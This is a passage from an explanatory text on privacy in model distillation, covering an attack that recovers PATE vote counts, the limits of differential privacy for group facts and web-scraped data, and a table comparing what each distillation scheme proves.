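4. Shift all the counts equally so that they add up to the number of teachers. This step is necessary because the frequencies depend only on the differences between counts.

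Suppose there are two classes and 250 teachers, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. If pneumonia wins 76% of the time, it must be ahead by about 40 votes, or 145 to 105. A thousand repeats would usually be enough to estimate this lead to within five votes.

Wang and colleagues simulated the attack with recorded votes from PATE teachers on handwritten digits and house numbers, using 15 inputs from each dataset. They used the same noise and total epsilons (1.97 and 4.96) as the 2018 version of PATE. On average, the attack miscounted 11% of the votes for digits and 5% for house numbers. With 10,000 repeats, the error was often as low as 3%, at epsilons of roughly 1 to 12.

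More noise made the attack more accurate. Without noise, the leading class always wins, and the attacker learns nothing about the others. If one class leads another by 240 votes and the noise has a standard deviation of 40, the trailing class wins about once in 90,000 attempts, so the attacker would probably never see it win. At a standard deviation of 100, the trailing class wins 4.5% of the time, so the attacker sees it win often enough to estimate the lead.

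The counts can reveal facts about the person described in the query. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict income from census data, after removing the columns on education. The models' predictions tended to agree less for people with doctorates, who made up about 1% of the data. One rule labelled anyone with less than 75% agreement as a doctorate holder. In a test with equal numbers of people with and without doctorates, 75% of those labels were correct. At the real proportion, only about 3% would be correct, so a label is weak evidence about any one person.

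None of this contradicts PATE's proof, which concerns the effect of one training record. In the two-class example, removing Alice's record would change the lead by at most two votes, less than the attacker's margin of error after a thousand repeats. Detecting that change reliably would take many more repeats, and each one adds to epsilon. The attack instead reveals how the teachers as a whole respond to an input, which may describe someone who is not in the training data.

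The attack needs repeated access to the noisy vote, so someone with only the released student cannot run it. It is a threat when the owner offers the vote as an online service, or when several organisations run PATE together without a trusted centre. The owner could store the first answer to each question and repeat it, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around this by changing the input slightly.

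### Facts about groups

Differential privacy does not hide general patterns, which the student is supposed to learn. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, describes a privacy-preserving analysis partly as one that provides useful information about the population.

A hospital's model may show that people who take a certain medicine usually have diabetes. Anyone who knows that Alice takes it can conclude that she probably has diabetes, whether or not her record was in the data. Differential privacy limits only the additional risk from including her record. It would protect her in the earlier hospital example, where the attacker first had to establish that her record was in the data.

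### Is web data public?

PATE does not protect its reference data, which may be sensitive even if anyone can download it. The main debate concerns a related practice, in which developers train a model on web data without privacy protection and then adapt it to private data with differential privacy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that developers should not call such a model "privacy-preserving", because it can still leak the web data.

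They imagine a company that adapts the language model GPT-2 to its customers' messages with an epsilon of 0.1. A user called Peter W. begins a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that its guarantee covers only the messages. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 really had memorised this man's contact details, which he had put in a report to the government several years earlier.

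Tramèr and colleagues dispute the objection that the harm occurred when the details went online, not when a developer trained on them, because a model can spread information far beyond its original context. They compare this to doxxing, which can harm people even if it only collects details that were already available. They also argue that explaining the guarantee better would be hard, because people already find differential privacy difficult to understand and would now also have to know which of their data counts as private. They worry that leaks of "public" data could reduce trust in differential privacy where organisations apply it to all the data they collect, as in a census.

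Later evidence supports their concern about web data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions that users had downloaded about two million times. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the collection contained at least 136,000 images of résumés. They also estimated that the collection's face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces.

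People often did not agree to this use of their data. Hong and colleagues point out that to opt out, people must know that their data is in the collection and then find it. Website owners are also increasingly restricting the use of their text to train AI, according to research by Longpre and colleagues cited in *How Do Data Owners Say No* (2025). The collection that Hong and colleagues examined used copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many sites had added such restrictions.

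A student that only classifies images cannot output a phone number, so the main risk to its reference data is membership inference. That risk matters less for photographs of house numbers than for medical images that someone put online by mistake. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using curated sources or data whose owners have explicitly agreed to this use. When they wrote, it was unclear whether such data would work as well as data collected indiscriminately from the web.

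Tramèr and colleagues also question whether tests with public data give a realistic picture of accuracy, because the "public" and "private" data often come from nearly the same source. This concern applies to PATE, whose student for handwritten digits used 9,000 reference images from the same collection as the private ones. A hospital may have no such close match. Tramèr and colleagues cite later research in which models trained first on large collections of general images did well on chest X-rays with differential privacy. However, that research included no model trained privately from scratch, so it does not show how much the general images helped.

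### What each scheme proves

The proofs in this table assume that the owner chose the reference data independently of the private data, or selected it only through the teacher's answers or the noisy labels.

| Scheme | What a proof establishes | What researchers have only measured | Whose data it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMP | The student leaks no more than the teacher | How much less the student leaks | The teacher's members, but not the reference data |
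| Data-free distillation | The student leaks no more than the teacher | How much less the student leaks | The teacher's members |
| Self-distillation | Nothing | Attacks on the student | All private records |
| SELENA | One exact query to the group of teachers reveals nothing about that record; the student has only a partial limit | Other attacks on the student, including those on canaries | All private records |
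| Cross-distillation | Nothing | Average attack accuracy | All private records |
| PATE | Differential privacy for the student | The student's accuracy, and any protection beyond what epsilon guarantees | Each private record, or each person if one teacher gets all their records; not the reference data |
| Student of a DP-SGD teacher | Differential privacy with the teacher's epsilon | The student's accuracy, and any protection beyond what epsilon guarantees | Each of the teacher's private records, but not the reference data |
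| Data-free distillation with noisy labels | A stated epsilon, although the noise may be too small for it | The student's accuracy | The teacher's members |
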